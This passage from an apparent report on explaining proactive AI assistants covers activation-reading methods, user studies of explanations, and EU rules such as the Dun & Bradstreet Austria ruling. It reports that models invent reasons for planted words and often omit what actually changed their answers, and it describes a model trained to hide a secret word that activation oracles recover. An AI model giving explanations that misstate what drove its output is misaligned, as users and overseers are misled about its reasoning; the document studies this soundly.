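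In another experiment, he put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to write that. The model usually called the word an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into its activations from before the reply, it more often accepted the word as its own and gave a reason for writing it. The model's answer therefore depended partly on its earlier activity and not just on rereading the text, although the reason it gave was invented.

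A 20 per cent success rate refutes the claim that models never have such access, but it is far too low for an assistant that has to explain itself to users every day. Spotting an artificially strong "bread" concept is also probably easier than working out which of forty emails led to a suggestion.

### Translating activations into sentences

A probe can detect only what researchers chose in advance to look for. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) proposed a way to ask open questions. A decoder receives a model's activations together with a question, such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?", and learns from many examples to answer in ordinary language. Choi and colleagues' decoders work this way. Because the decoder is itself a language model, it can write a fluent answer that the activations don't support, so its answers need to be checked separately.

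Choi and colleagues tested their decoders by adjusting the activations until the decoder output a different country or gender, then letting the original model continue from the altered activations. The model's behaviour tended to change to match when the decoder read every layer, but often stayed the same when the decoder read only one middle layer. Neither decoder was clearly better at reading attributes, so comparing their accuracy would not have revealed this difference.

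Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained decoders on more varied tasks and tested them on situations very different from their training. In one test, they had trained a model to get the user to guess a secret word, such as "tree", without writing it. They could read the word from the model's activations using the decoder, which they call an oracle. The test is convincing because the researchers knew the word and it didn't appear in the model's text.

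*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an activation oracle, a model that answers questions about another model's activations, may reconstruct the surrounding text from those activations and answer from that. Suppose a user asks an assistant about two tickets to a metal concert. The oracle could recover the words "two tickets" from the assistant's activations and conclude by itself that the user likes metal. Its answer, "The assistant takes her for a metal fan," would then be the oracle's own guess. A tester could catch this by using cases in which the text suggests one thing and the assistant acts on another. If the assistant treats the tickets as a present and offers gift ideas, an oracle that still answers "metal fan" is working from the text.

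*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) makes such guesses harder by passing the activations through a bottleneck, a short list of concepts from which the decoder has to answer. Training rewards the decoder for predicting what the model will do, which ties the explanation to behaviour, as simulatability does. However, a concept can predict a suggestion without causing it.

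Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, train the model to describe itself instead of using a separate translator. They take the correct answers for this training from existing methods of studying networks, including measurements of how much particular words in the input influenced the output. The concert assistant would have to report something very similar about the receipt. Training a model to explain itself generally worked better than training a different model to do so, even when the other model was considerably more capable. However, the model also learns from any errors in those methods, and its description of a new mailbox is only a prediction of what a measurement would find, so the company would still have to remove some receipts and check.

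### The words a model is ready to use

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the part of a model's activity that it can put into words. Their method, the Jacobian lens, needs no second language model. For each layer, the researchers measured how small changes in the activations affect the model's final layer, both at the current word and at later ones, and averaged the results over a thousand texts. This gives a table of numbers *J* for the layer. Leaving out a rescaling step, the lens computes

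scores = *W* · *J* · *h*,

where *W* is the model's own table for turning its final activations into a score for each token. The highest scores belong to the words that activations like *h* tend, on average, to make the model write sooner or later. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting, the lens showed "nine" and, in later layers, "seven".

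The researchers tested the readings by changing the model's internal activity. They asked Claude to think of a sport, and just before it answered, the lens showed "Soccer". When they replaced the component for soccer with one for rugby, Claude answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories of such trials, the replacement was among the model's five most likely answers 88 per cent of the time.

They also split the activations for whole concepts into the part that the lens can express and the remainder. The expressible part accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variation, yet swapping it succeeded in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the remainder. In a variant of Lindsey's experiment, they injected concepts during the user's message, and Claude named the right one in most trials. This task was easier than Lindsey's because the researchers had already written the start of the answer,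 in which Claude claimed to have noticed a thought, so Claude only had to name it.

Another of their experiments helps explain why self-explanations leave things out. Claude continued a passage set in the past and used the past tense correctly, but the word "past" never appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked when the events had taken place, "past" did appear while Claude was reading the same passage. So the model can use a property without representing it in a form it is ready to put into words.

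If that also applies to guesses about people, an assistant could automatically treat every purchase as a sign of the buyer's taste, just as it automatically keeps to one verb tense. If asked about the concert afterwards, it could easily mention the receipt but would have trouble mentioning the assumption. Gurnee and colleagues did not test this.

### What stands between these methods and a phone

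All of these methods require access to the model's activations, and in practice to its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone can experiment with open models, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example of the Jacobian lens on one. The weights of the models behind ChatGPT and Gemini are not public, so only OpenAI and Google could add such readings to their assistants, and an outside auditor would need their help to repeat them.

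The methods differ in how much computing and skilled work they need. A probe takes one multiplication, and Holmov and colleagues' components add about 0.01 per cent to the size of a model. Choi and colleagues trained their larger decoder on eight H100 processors, and each question put to it requires running a second model as large as the first. Tracing a calculation step by step also takes skilled people, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues reported satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

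Long runs are a more basic obstacle, because the published tests mostly use short conversations and read the model's activity at a single moment. The concert assistant made its mistake in March, when it saved "enjoys heavy metal", and acted on it in May. A reading taken in May would show the model processing that note, but the activity that led it to infer a taste from a present would be gone. Storing all the activity is hardly practical. A model the size of TalkTuner's computes 5,120 numbers in each of 40 layers for every token. At two bytes per number, a million tokens of mail would take up about 400 gigabytes. The company could store the mail and rerun the model later, but it would need the same version of the model and the exact input the model had in March.

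Finally, a method may find something that has no everyday name. The basic Jacobian lens gives only single tokens, so for the woman's mailbox it might list "metal", "concert" and "brother" without showing whether she or her brother likes the music. The model's categories may also differ from the ones people use. In all three models that Holmov and colleagues studied, four directions were nearly the same: from hostile to conversational, from sceptical of AI to trusting it, from low to high tolerance of errors, and from adversarial to benign. A dashboard could therefore label a user "sceptical" or "hostile" from almost the same activity, depending on which word its designers had chosen.

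## What explanations do to the people who read them

Finding the real cause of a suggestion helps the user only if the explanation lets her understand the assistant better or correct it. Two studies asked people who had used a proactive system what they wanted from its explanations and what they gained from them. Their answers may be unreliable, because older experiments suggest that people can feel they understand a system after reading a reason that contains no information.

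### An agent that answered messages for its owner

*Co-Designing with Users the Explanations for a Proactive Auto-Response Messaging Agent* (Jain, Farzan and Lee, 2023) studies an agent that replies to text messages when it predicts that its owner is unavailable. The agent bases this prediction on 58 features of the owner's phone use and surroundings. Its reply gives the sender a reason, for example that the owner's phone is in a silent place or that she is usually less responsive at this time of day. The agent picks the reason from the features that most affected its prediction, as estimated by a method based on Shapley values.

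Fourteen people ran the agent on their own phones for two weeks, and the agent sent replies during the second week. They then spent an hour in pairs designing answers to two questions: why the agent had sent a reply, and why the reply contained that particular information. Members of six of the seven pairs wondered how the agent chose what to share. They also wanted it to explain why it sometimes didn't reply. One participant had entered a work location in the app, but the agent sent no replies from there, and the participant began to find the request for location data "kind of shady".

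Without explanations, people made up their own. One person saw the phone's camera icon while photographing their children and wrongly suspected the agent of using the camera. Another mistakenly thought the agent read the text of messages, because online searches lead to personalised adverts. Such guesses led people to ask for controls they didn't need, such as a way to change how the agent treated the content of a message.

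Six pairs wanted the agent to treat contacts differently, but their rules varied. One participant wanted an employer to get a formal, specific reply and a child to get a vaguer one. Another pair wanted to give the most detail to the people the owner texts most, such as her mother. Some participants also wanted the agent to withhold a reason unless it was, say, 90 per cent confident in it.

Even a true reason could fail to make sense to the sender. One participant imagined that friends who learned her phone was in a pocket would answer, "Good! it's in your pocket", and expect a reply. Her partner in the session pointed out that a phone on vibrate is hard to hear in a pocket, and she accepted this. The agent had named a feature it used without explaining how that feature supported its inference.

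The reply could also describe the prediction accurately but still be wrong about the person. As Jain and colleagues point out, the agent finds features that correlate with not answering, which may not be the cause. A dark room may have raised the predicted chance that the phone's owner was unavailable, when she was actually ignoring a political fundraiser. The sender doesn't know this and will probably read "her phone is in a dark place" as her excuse. The study did not include the people who received the replies.

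The owners mostly wanted reasons so that they could change something. "I could know 'why' all day," one participant said, and still not know how to make the agent stop. That participant's pair designed a list of explanations in which selecting one brings up actions, such as blocking a contact or rewriting future replies. Nobody built or tested these early sketches. Controls can also mislead, and *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* cites research in which controls that changed nothing still made people feel more in control. A thumbs-down button under an explanation should therefore be tested separately to see whether it changes the next reply.

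### An assistant that explained its silences

*Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* describes SpotMe, an assistant with built-in explanations for its silence. SpotMe is a browser extension that helps people explore a public dashboard about fatal police use of force in the United States. Every 15 seconds, it sends the language model GPT-5.4 the last 30 seconds of screenshots, speech, and mouse and keyboard activity. The model decides whether to stay silent, ask if the user wants help, or help directly. It weighs the strength of the evidence and the likely benefit against the downsides of intervening and of saying nothing, an approach that goes back to Horvitz.

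In the researchers' example, a user says that 70 per cent of the incidents involved Black people, while the chart in front of him shows 35 per cent. SpotMe corrects him and briefly explains why. If he opens a panel called the Audit, he can see what the assistant saw on the screen and heard, where his cursor was, what the assistant concluded and why it spoke. The Audit has similar entries for selected moments when SpotMe stayed silent.

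Sixteen people each used it in one session of about 90 minutes. They explored the dashboard first, then went through the Audit with a researcher, and finally changed SpotMe's settings. Before seeing the Audit, three had thought that SpotMe was silent because it was lagging or waiting to be asked. One of these three later described a silence as "a calculated decision". Asked whether seeing the silent decisions helped them understand how SpotMe decided, all 16 answered 5 or higher on a seven-point scale, with a mean of 6.44. SpotMe's explanations for stepping in scored 6.50.

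These ratings show that people liked the Audit and felt it helped, but not how much they learned from it, because the study had no comparison group and participants judged their own understanding. The researchers describe the Audit as an account written for users, not a trace of the model's reasoning, and they report no test of whether the evidence in an entry had produced the decision. Someone could therefore fully understand an entry and still come away with a false belief about SpotMe.

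Entries about the user's own settings are better supported. If she switches off the microphone, the software removes her speech before the model receives anything. If she forbids direct help, the software blocks it and records what the model would otherwise have chosen to do. That record can then support an explanation such as "I stayed silent because you turned this kind of help off."

Five of the 16 participants disagreed with a decision SpotMe made or with part of its justification. One told it, "Don't stay silent next time", and another agreed that it was right to correct a misused word but disagreed with its explanation of why. Five could see what SpotMe had sensed but not how it used that to make a guess about them. "How would it know I'm confused?" one asked, and wondered whether it had timed the clicks or watched for an unsteady cursor. Yet 15 of the 16 had rated the information easy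 to make sense of. The entries stated the evidence and the conclusion clearly but left out the step between them.

### Reasons with nothing in them

A well-known 1978 experiment suggests that a reason may need little content to persuade people. The psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues had a researcher approach 120 people at a library's copying machine and ask to go first. Some people heard only the request, while others also heard either a real reason, that the researcher was in a rush, or an empty one: "May I use the xerox machine, because I have to make copies?" When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60 per cent agreed without a reason, 94 per cent with the real one and 93 per cent with the empty one.

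Those figures are for a small favour, comparable to accepting a concert recommendation. People may look harder at the reason when more depends on it, such as when deciding whether to let an assistant cancel a booking.

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested the idea on software. Thirty people with a background in IT used a nutrition app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. One group saw no explanations, another saw empty ones such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm," and the third saw explanations covering calories, nutritional values and the system's level of certainty.

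| Of the ten people in each group | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Felt they had understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

More people felt they had understood the algorithm after reading the empty explanations than after reading the real ones, although four people in the real group felt strongly that they had understood it and nobody in the empty group did. Even the "real" explanations described calculations that no program had carried out, because Eiband and colleagues had not built a recommender. All ten people who read these explanations said they trusted the algorithm.

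The groups are too small to support firm conclusions. If four of the 20 people in the first two groups were going to choose the salad whatever they read, chance alone would put all four in the same group about 9 per cent of the time. The real explanations also seem to have changed how people reached their choice. Five people who read them turned the salad down because its advantage over the other meals looked too slight to override the mother's tastes, a judgement nobody could make from "it was calculated by the algorithm".

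Eiband and colleagues suggest using empty explanations as a baseline in future studies, as drug trials use a placebo. This would be valuable in a study like SpotMe's. One group would get Audit entries, and another would get entries of the same length containing only the claim that SpotMe weighed the context and judged silence appropriate. If both groups rated their understanding at 6.4, researchers could learn little from the rating about the content of the entries.

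### Convincing reasons for a frog's moves

Readers can also be satisfied with an explanation that is full of relevant detail but unrelated to how the decision was made. In *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) used *Frogger*, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a busy road and then a river on floating logs. They had sixty people play it and say aloud why they made each move. They then trained a neural network on more than 2,000 of these remarks to produce a human-sounding reason for any move in any position, such as "I move to the left so I can jump onto the next log."

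Another 128 people watched five moves, each with three reasons: one from the network, one picked at random from the players' remarks, and one that three researchers had agreed was the best human reason. They rated each reason for how well it justified the move and helped them understand it, how human it seemed, and how much confidence it gave them in the frog's ability. The network's reasons scored far above the random ones but significantly below the best human ones.

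The moves in the videos came from human players, so when people rated how well a reason helped them "understand why the agent behaved as it did", there was no artificial agent to understand. Ehsan and colleagues say the method aims to produce what a person might have said in the same situation, and that the reasons need not reveal how an agent really decides. The project's first paper, *Rationalization* (Harrison and Ehsan, 2017), called the technique "AI rationalization". The later paper drops the word, partly because it can suggest making excuses.

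In a second experiment, 65 people compared two versions of the network. One received only the squares around the frog and gave short reasons, while the other received the whole board and gave longer ones. Both explained the same moves, so any difference in people's confidence came from the text. Forty-eight people felt more confident in the agent with the longer reasons, and 15 in the agent with the shorter ones. One person said that the agent with the longer reasons seemed to "try to think it through".

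A language model writes far better reasons than this network did. If a company chooses the wording of its assistant's explanations by asking users which they prefer, it could easily end up with the fullest and most thoughtful-sounding version, regardless of what produced the suggestion. The 2009 study of why and why-not explanations by Lim, Dey and Avrahami is a better example because it tested participants on how the system worked.

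### Explanations that the reader can check

Results are mixed on whether explanations protect people from bad advice. In some experiments, explanations helped people notice a system's failures, but in others people accepted wrong answers along with the reasons for them. This may be because, as Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued in 2024, an explanation improves decisions only as far as it lets the reader verify the advice, which most explanations don't do. *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* takes up this argument and adds that explanations can increase people's reliance on advice without helping them verify it.

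If a program suggests a crossword answer and explains the pun in the clue, the solver can see at once whether the word fits. If it says instead that the word is common in crosswords of this type, she has a reason to believe it but nothing to check. SpotMe's correction of the 70 per cent figure could be checked as easily as the pun, since the user only had to look at the chart.

Users can check only part of an explanation of why an assistant guessed they wanted something. The woman with the concert tickets can open the receipt and knows whether she likes metal, but she can't check whether the receipt led to the suggestion.

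She can check enough to stop a bad suggestion from doing harm, which is most of what Fok and Weld ask for. If she dislikes metal, she won't go. But making explanations easy to check carries a risk, because adding true, familiar facts to a message makes its claim about the cause more credible, even though the facts don't support that claim.

Some users found ways to check causes themselves. One participant in the messaging study suspected that the agent had learned her working hours, so she asked her partner to text her during them, and the agent replied that she was usually busy then. SpotMe's users could switch off a channel, such as the microphone, and see what changed. These tests are rough because the user's situation has changed by the second try, and the messaging agent also retrained its model every day without notifying users. Another participant concluded that the agent didn't support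 Google Voice after a day without replies, but it answered a Google Voice message the next day.

An assistant could make such tests much easier with a button that reruns the suggestion without a chosen item and shows both results. The user could then check the claim that the receipt mattered, though randomness and backup causes could make the result misleading. She would still have to trust the company to run the test honestly.

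### What an explanation can cost

A proactive assistant has to interrupt the user before it can explain itself, whereas a user who asked for something is already paying attention. *ProAgent* warns that frequent or unnecessary help easily becomes intrusive. In the SpotMe study, 13 of 16 people rated the timing of its help favourably, but one felt "pressure" and "self-consciousness" when it responded to a half-formed thought, and another found it "a step ahead of me". Adding a reason to the message can't undo these effects, and it gives the user more to read. Neither study compared the same suggestion with and without its reason, so they don't show how much of the burden comes from the explanation.

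Explanations also reveal what the assistant has been observing. Torkamaan, Barbu and Ziegler (2019) warn in *How Can They Know That?* that recommendations drawn from people's behaviour can cause discomfort, anxiety or a sense of creepiness. That can happen without an explanation, but a sentence naming the evidence leaves people in no doubt that they were observed. Some of TalkTuner's participants disliked seeing what the chatbot presumed about them, even though they valued the panel. SpotMe's guesses were mild by comparison, mostly that somebody was confused or making progress, so the study can't show how people would react to reading that an assistant thinks they are pregnant or in debt.

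Leaving out the evidence can also worry people. The messaging agent's users imagined that it used their cameras and read their texts, which was worse than the truth. Telling them what the agent did not use might have reassured them.

Once people know what an assistant looks at, some change their behavior so that it will notice them. One SpotMe user highlighted text on purpose because "I know it looks for my clicks", and another started asking leading questions. Three more expected to make this kind of effort if they switched a channel off, and one of them thought it would be tiring. The researchers call this legibility work. Only five of the 16 participants did it or expected to, and the study required everyone to think aloud while the assistant listened. Still, the findings suggest that a faithful explanation can become less accurate after people read it. If people used to highlight text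 because it interested them and now do it to get the assistant's attention, the old inference no longer holds.

The evidence behind an inference may also belong to someone other than the user. A SpotMe user worried that her husband would walk in and start a personal conversation while the microphone was on, and she wanted the assistant to filter it out. An explanation can expose such material a second time. For example, an assistant might suggest that the user call her sister "because she wrote that her test results are back", and the sentence might appear on a screen in a meeting, although the sister wrote only to the user and had no say in this. Naming only "a message from your sister" and showing its content only when the user taps would avoid most of the harm. Neither study measured how the people in the data, who are the hardest group to ask, feel about it.

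The risk most specific to inferred intent is that the user may adopt the stated intent as her own. An assistant that says "you seem to want to get out more" may be describing a wish she already has or giving her a new one. One user of SpotMe turned off its interpretations of the data because being told what to think about the patterns felt "kind of risky". Another wanted ideas for further exploration but feared they would set an agenda. Something like this did happen in the Lumière sessions, where users tried features that the hidden experts mentioned.

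But that was the effect of advice, and none of these studies isolated the effect of stating a user's intent to them. An experiment could test this by giving two groups the same concert suggestion, one with "because you want to go out more" and one without, and asking everyone a week later what they want to do with their evenings. If more people in the first group said they wanted to go out, users' agreement with a guess would be even weaker evidence that the assistant had guessed correctly.

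### Short reasons, with more on request

Most of these drawbacks get worse as the explanation gets longer, which is the main argument for showing one short reason and keeping the rest a tap away. Jain and colleagues add that a proactive agent may take many actions in a short time, and that people given a full explanation of each will stop reading, as they do with privacy policies. SpotMe used this layout, with a brief reason next to its message and the details in the Audit.

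The *Frogger* participants preferred the longer reasons, including when a robot had made a mistake (46 to 17) or done something unexpected (45 to 18). But they were watching five short videos with nothing else to do, and they were choosing a style in general, so the result doesn't show that they would want a paragraph under every notification.

Detail given only on request doesn't help users who never ask for it, and neither study of a proactive system shows how often people would ask. SpotMe's Audit was on the screen from the start, but the researchers introduced it and asked participants to go through it. In the messaging study, researchers reminded people every evening to note what had puzzled them, then gave them an hour to talk about it. In ordinary use, people are most likely to ask when a suggestion surprises them. They have no reason to ask about a wrong guess that looks reasonable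 or a message that never came.

*Explanation to Avert Surprise* (Gervasio, Myers and colleagues, 2018) proposes that a system should volunteer a brief explanation when it predicts that its behavior will surprise the user, before she starts to think it is faulty. A messaging agent, for example, might tell its owner in advance that it ignores her work location, which would have spared one participant a good deal of suspicion. But this rule protects the system's reputation better than it protects the user, because wrong guesses that she finds believable don't surprise her and so go unexplained.

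It would be safer for the assistant to volunteer more explanation whenever its evidence is weak or the action is hard to reverse, whether or not it expects the user to be surprised. The short reason should then include the part of the guess that she is best able to refute. "Because of one ticket order in March" is about as long as "Because you like metal," but it gives her a chance to remember that the tickets were for someone else's birthday, instead of accepting the guess without checking it.

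## The Dun & Bradstreet Austria ruling and the right to an explanation

Companies mostly choose how much their assistants explain. In the European Union, however, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires them to explain certain automated decisions about people. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) set out what such an explanation must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. The case concerned a phone contract and a company whose explanation did not seem to match what its system had done.

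### A refusal over ten euros a month

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet. The customer, called CK in the judgment, went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The company challenged the order in court, claiming that it didn't have to tell her anything more because of a trade secret.

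Dun & Bradstreet had told CK a score and said that certain socio-demographic data went into it with "equal weighting". In 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that this was not enough. The company provided nothing further, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that it had met its obligation. CK then took the city to the Administrative Court in Vienna.

The Vienna court noticed that the information CK had received showed her to have very good credit standing, even though the operator had turned her down because she was assessed as unable to pay €10 a month. That information therefore couldn't explain the refusal. The CJEU did not decide whether Dun & Bradstreet's account was false, because it interprets EU law and leaves the facts to national courts.

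The Vienna court appointed an expert, who listed what the company should hand over: the data about CK, the formula, the value CK got for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert said the company should also list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check this information. The Vienna court asked the CJEU how much of this the GDPR required, and warned that the right to information would be worthless if companies could give false answers.

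### The procedure "actually applied"

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The CJEU interpreted this as a genuine right to an explanation of how the mechanism works and of the result in the case of the person affected. The company has to explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, concisely and in plain language, so that she can understand which of her data it used. The court's non-binding press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used". The explanation supports her right under the GDPR to contest the decision, which she can hardly do without knowing the reasons.

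Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible. Suppose a score is the average of three values between 0 and 100, for age, address and sex, and the operator accepts anyone who scores at least 50. A customer with values of 30, 40 and 65 averages 45, so the operator refuses her. She couldn't learn from even this simple formula that her age and address had pulled her score down. Telling her that the three values are weighted equally wouldn't explain the refusal either, because the same weighting applies to the customers the operator accepts.

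The CJEU suggested that the Vienna court might accept an explanation of how much the result would have changed with different data. Here, that could be "If your address had scored 55 instead of 40, you would have passed." The customer can act on this, for example by pointing out that the company has her old address.

CK can check that the data about her are correct, and she can demand the profile that the phone operator actually received. If that profile differs from the score she was shown, Dun & Bradstreet has to explain how it arrived at the profile. The CJEU did not endorse the expert's list of scores or say that CK must be able to verify the explanation herself. To find out whether the explanation is true, she will probably need the data protection authority, which has the power to obtain the necessary information from the company.

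The same procedure applies to trade secrets. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow this.

### The ruling compared with a full answer

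The CJEU's standard covers much of what a proactive assistant would have to explain:

| Part of a full answer | Position under the ruling |
|---|---|
| The evidence, and whether anything else supported the guess | The company must make clear which of her data it used |
| The inferred intent, and how confidently the system held it | She can obtain the profile; the CJEU set no separate rule on confidence |
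| Why the system acted rather than waited or asked | Arguably part of the "procedure", if software made that choice |
| What would have changed the outcome | A suitable way to explain, but not a compulsory one |
| How to correct it | Separate rights to correct the data and to contest the decision |

The third row matters more for assistants than it did for CK. She had applied for a contract, so she knew why somebody was assessing her at that moment.

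### Could a model's self-explanation be enough?

Suppose an assistant built on a language model makes a decision covered by this right. When the user asks for an explanation, the company has the model write one and forwards it. The text would probably be concise and intelligible, but the company also has to describe what its system actually did. The experiments with planted hints showed that models often fail to mention what changed their answers, so a company that forwards the text untested doesn't know whether it has complied.

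The ruling does allow simplification, because it requires relevant information rather than a complete account. An explanation could therefore leave out the arithmetic inside the network. But if the assistant had relied on the receipt for the concert tickets, the explanation would have to mention it, since the user is entitled to know which of her data the system used.

The company also cannot argue that nobody understands its model, because the CJEU held that complexity does not remove the duty to explain. Even if the company does not understand the model's weights, it can describe the parts its engineers built, such as the mailbox search, the stored notes and the written instructions on when to act. It can also run counterfactual tests and report, for example, "The assistant made this decision in 18 of 20 runs with the receipt and in 1 of 20 without it."

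A strict court might object that such a result shows what the decision depended on but not the procedure that led to it. That objection would be hard to reconcile with the CJEU's suggestion about varying the data. Timing is probably a greater obstacle, because a user may ask for an explanation months later, when the company may no longer be able to repeat the run.

### A concert, a meeting and a refund

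CK's right applies to decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR, which are based solely on automated processing and have legal effects for a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without human intervention. The CJEU did not discuss why a contract worth €10 a month was significant enough, so its ruling gives little guidance on borderline cases.

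The concert tip clearly does not entitle the woman to an explanation. The assistant does profile her, since the GDPR's definition of profiling includes predicting preferences and interests, but she can ignore the message without consequence. European data protection authorities take a similar view of most targeted advertising in their guidelines on automated decisions, revised in 2018, which the CJEU cites. They make exceptions, for instance for someone in financial difficulty who keeps receiving advertisements for high-interest loans. An assistant that read her overdue bills and suggested such a loan every week might therefore owe her an explanation.

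Suppose the assistant infers from a few cancelled appointments that the user wants her Fridays free, and declines an invitation without asking her. The effect is trivial if the invitation was to a weekly catch-up with colleagues, but she may lose a job if it was to an interview. That could be significant enough, though the company might reply that the assistant made no decision about her and only carried out her wishes badly, a dispute the ruling doesn't settle.

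Someone trying to schedule a meeting with the assistant's user may have a stronger case than the user. If an employer's assistant turns down an applicant's request for an interview and no human reviews it, the case closely resembles the GDPR's recruiting example. The applicant could ask the employer which of her data the assistant had used, and the employer would owe her an explanation even though the intent the assistant inferred was the employer's.

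A purchase has a legal effect because it commits the user to pay. However, OpenAI's dots need her approval for each purchase, and a purchase she has considered and approved is no longer solely automated. The approval step protects her money but probably removes her right to an explanation, just when she needs one to decide whether to buy. The guidelines do say that human involvement must be more than a token gesture, but they were written with a company's staff in mind, not a user who taps "approve" in a hurry.

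She may also have a right to an explanation if a dot drafts a $300 claim under a shop's price-match policy, she approves it, and the shop's software rejects it without human involvement. The rejection could deny her money that the shop had promised. The shop could not necessarily avoid having to explain by buying a fraud score from another firm. The CJEU held in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment that producing a credit score can itself be the automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

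### Reading and correcting the guess

People can request a copy of their personal data whether or not anything significant has happened to them. The CJEU said that CK could use this right to obtain the credit profile the company had generated about her. By the same reasoning, a European user could ask for the stored sentence "enjoys heavy metal" or the notes a dot keeps about her. A guess that exists only in a model's activations while it writes a reply is a harder case, because the company may have no record to copy.

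Article 16 of the GDPR lets people correct inaccurate data and complete incomplete data, if necessary by adding a statement. The guidelines describe a patient whom a surgery's computer places in a group likely to develop heart disease. The profile can be statistically accurate even if he never falls ill, but he may still add a statement to it. Similarly, "57 per cent likely to enjoy heavy metal" might be a correct calculation about a woman who hates it. She could have the company record that the tickets were a present, which would help her more than disputing the percentage.

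### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains another right to an explanation, which applies even when a human makes the final decision. Under Article 86, an organisation that bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems must explain to the affected person the role of the system and the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The systems include many of those used in recruitment, credit scoring and education. An ordinary personal assistant isn't among them, and the Act doesn't place this duty on people who use AI privately. An employer whose assistant ranks job applicants could well fall under Article 86.

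Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, the EU adopted an amending law, the AI part of its "Omnibus" package, on 29 June 2026. This law postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as Clubic's interview *EDRi* (2026) reports. The August 2028 date is for AI built into regulated products, so December 2027 is the relevant date here.

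Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, which suggests that the right already applies. But the right depends on a system being classified as high-risk, and the classification rules are in the same chapter as the postponed duties. A company could therefore argue that nobody can invoke Article 86 before December 2027, so its status in December 2026 is uncertain.

### Ads and recommendations on platforms

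The Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, requires explanations even when little is at stake. Under Article 26, an online platform must let users see, directly from an ad, the main parameters it used to target them and, where possible, how to change those parameters. In the invented example of Northgate Loans, an explanation that mentioned the interest in Facebook but not the interest in Alcoholics Anonymous would probably not satisfy this rule. The Act also bans platforms from targeting ads through profiling that uses health data or other sensitive information.

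Article 27 covers recommender systems, the software that selects or ranks what a platform shows. The platform has to state in its terms and conditions which criteria matter most and why. Users can learn from this how recommendations work in general, but not why they received a particular concert tip.

These duties apply to services that store users' content and disseminate it to the public, which probably excludes an assistant that reads one woman's mail and writes only to her. If a café pays to appear in her Facebook feed, the platform has to label the ad and explain the targeting. It is unclear whether Article 26 would apply if the café paid to appear in her assistant's suggestions instead.

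### Amendments still under negotiation

The GDPR may change. The European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, and the member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations can begin only after the European Parliament adopts its own position, which Rudl expects in February (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). The rights that CK relied on were therefore unchanged as of December 2026.

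Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) explains that the Council's proposal would let a company treat an access request, including one to see an assistant's guesses, as excessive if it can show "an abusive intention", such as a stream of near-identical requests meant only to cause harm. A single question about a concert would be safe, but a user who asks every month to see what her assistant has added might have to defend her motives.

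The Commission also wanted to restructure Article 22, on which the right to an explanation depends. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that an early Council compromise appeared to have dropped this change.

The most disputed clause, Article 88bis, would support companies that claim a "legitimate interest" in using personal data to develop or operate AI. *AI* (2026), by the privacy campaign group noyb, calls this "digital expropriation" and argues that such use would automatically become lawful. The European Law Blog's more measured *A Tempting Shortcut* notes that the existing legal test would keep its wording, but objects that lawmakers would settle in advance part of what companies now have to show case by case. The clause could make it easier for a company to infer the tastes of the woman with the concert tickets from her mail without her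 consent, but she would keep her right to see what the company had inferred.
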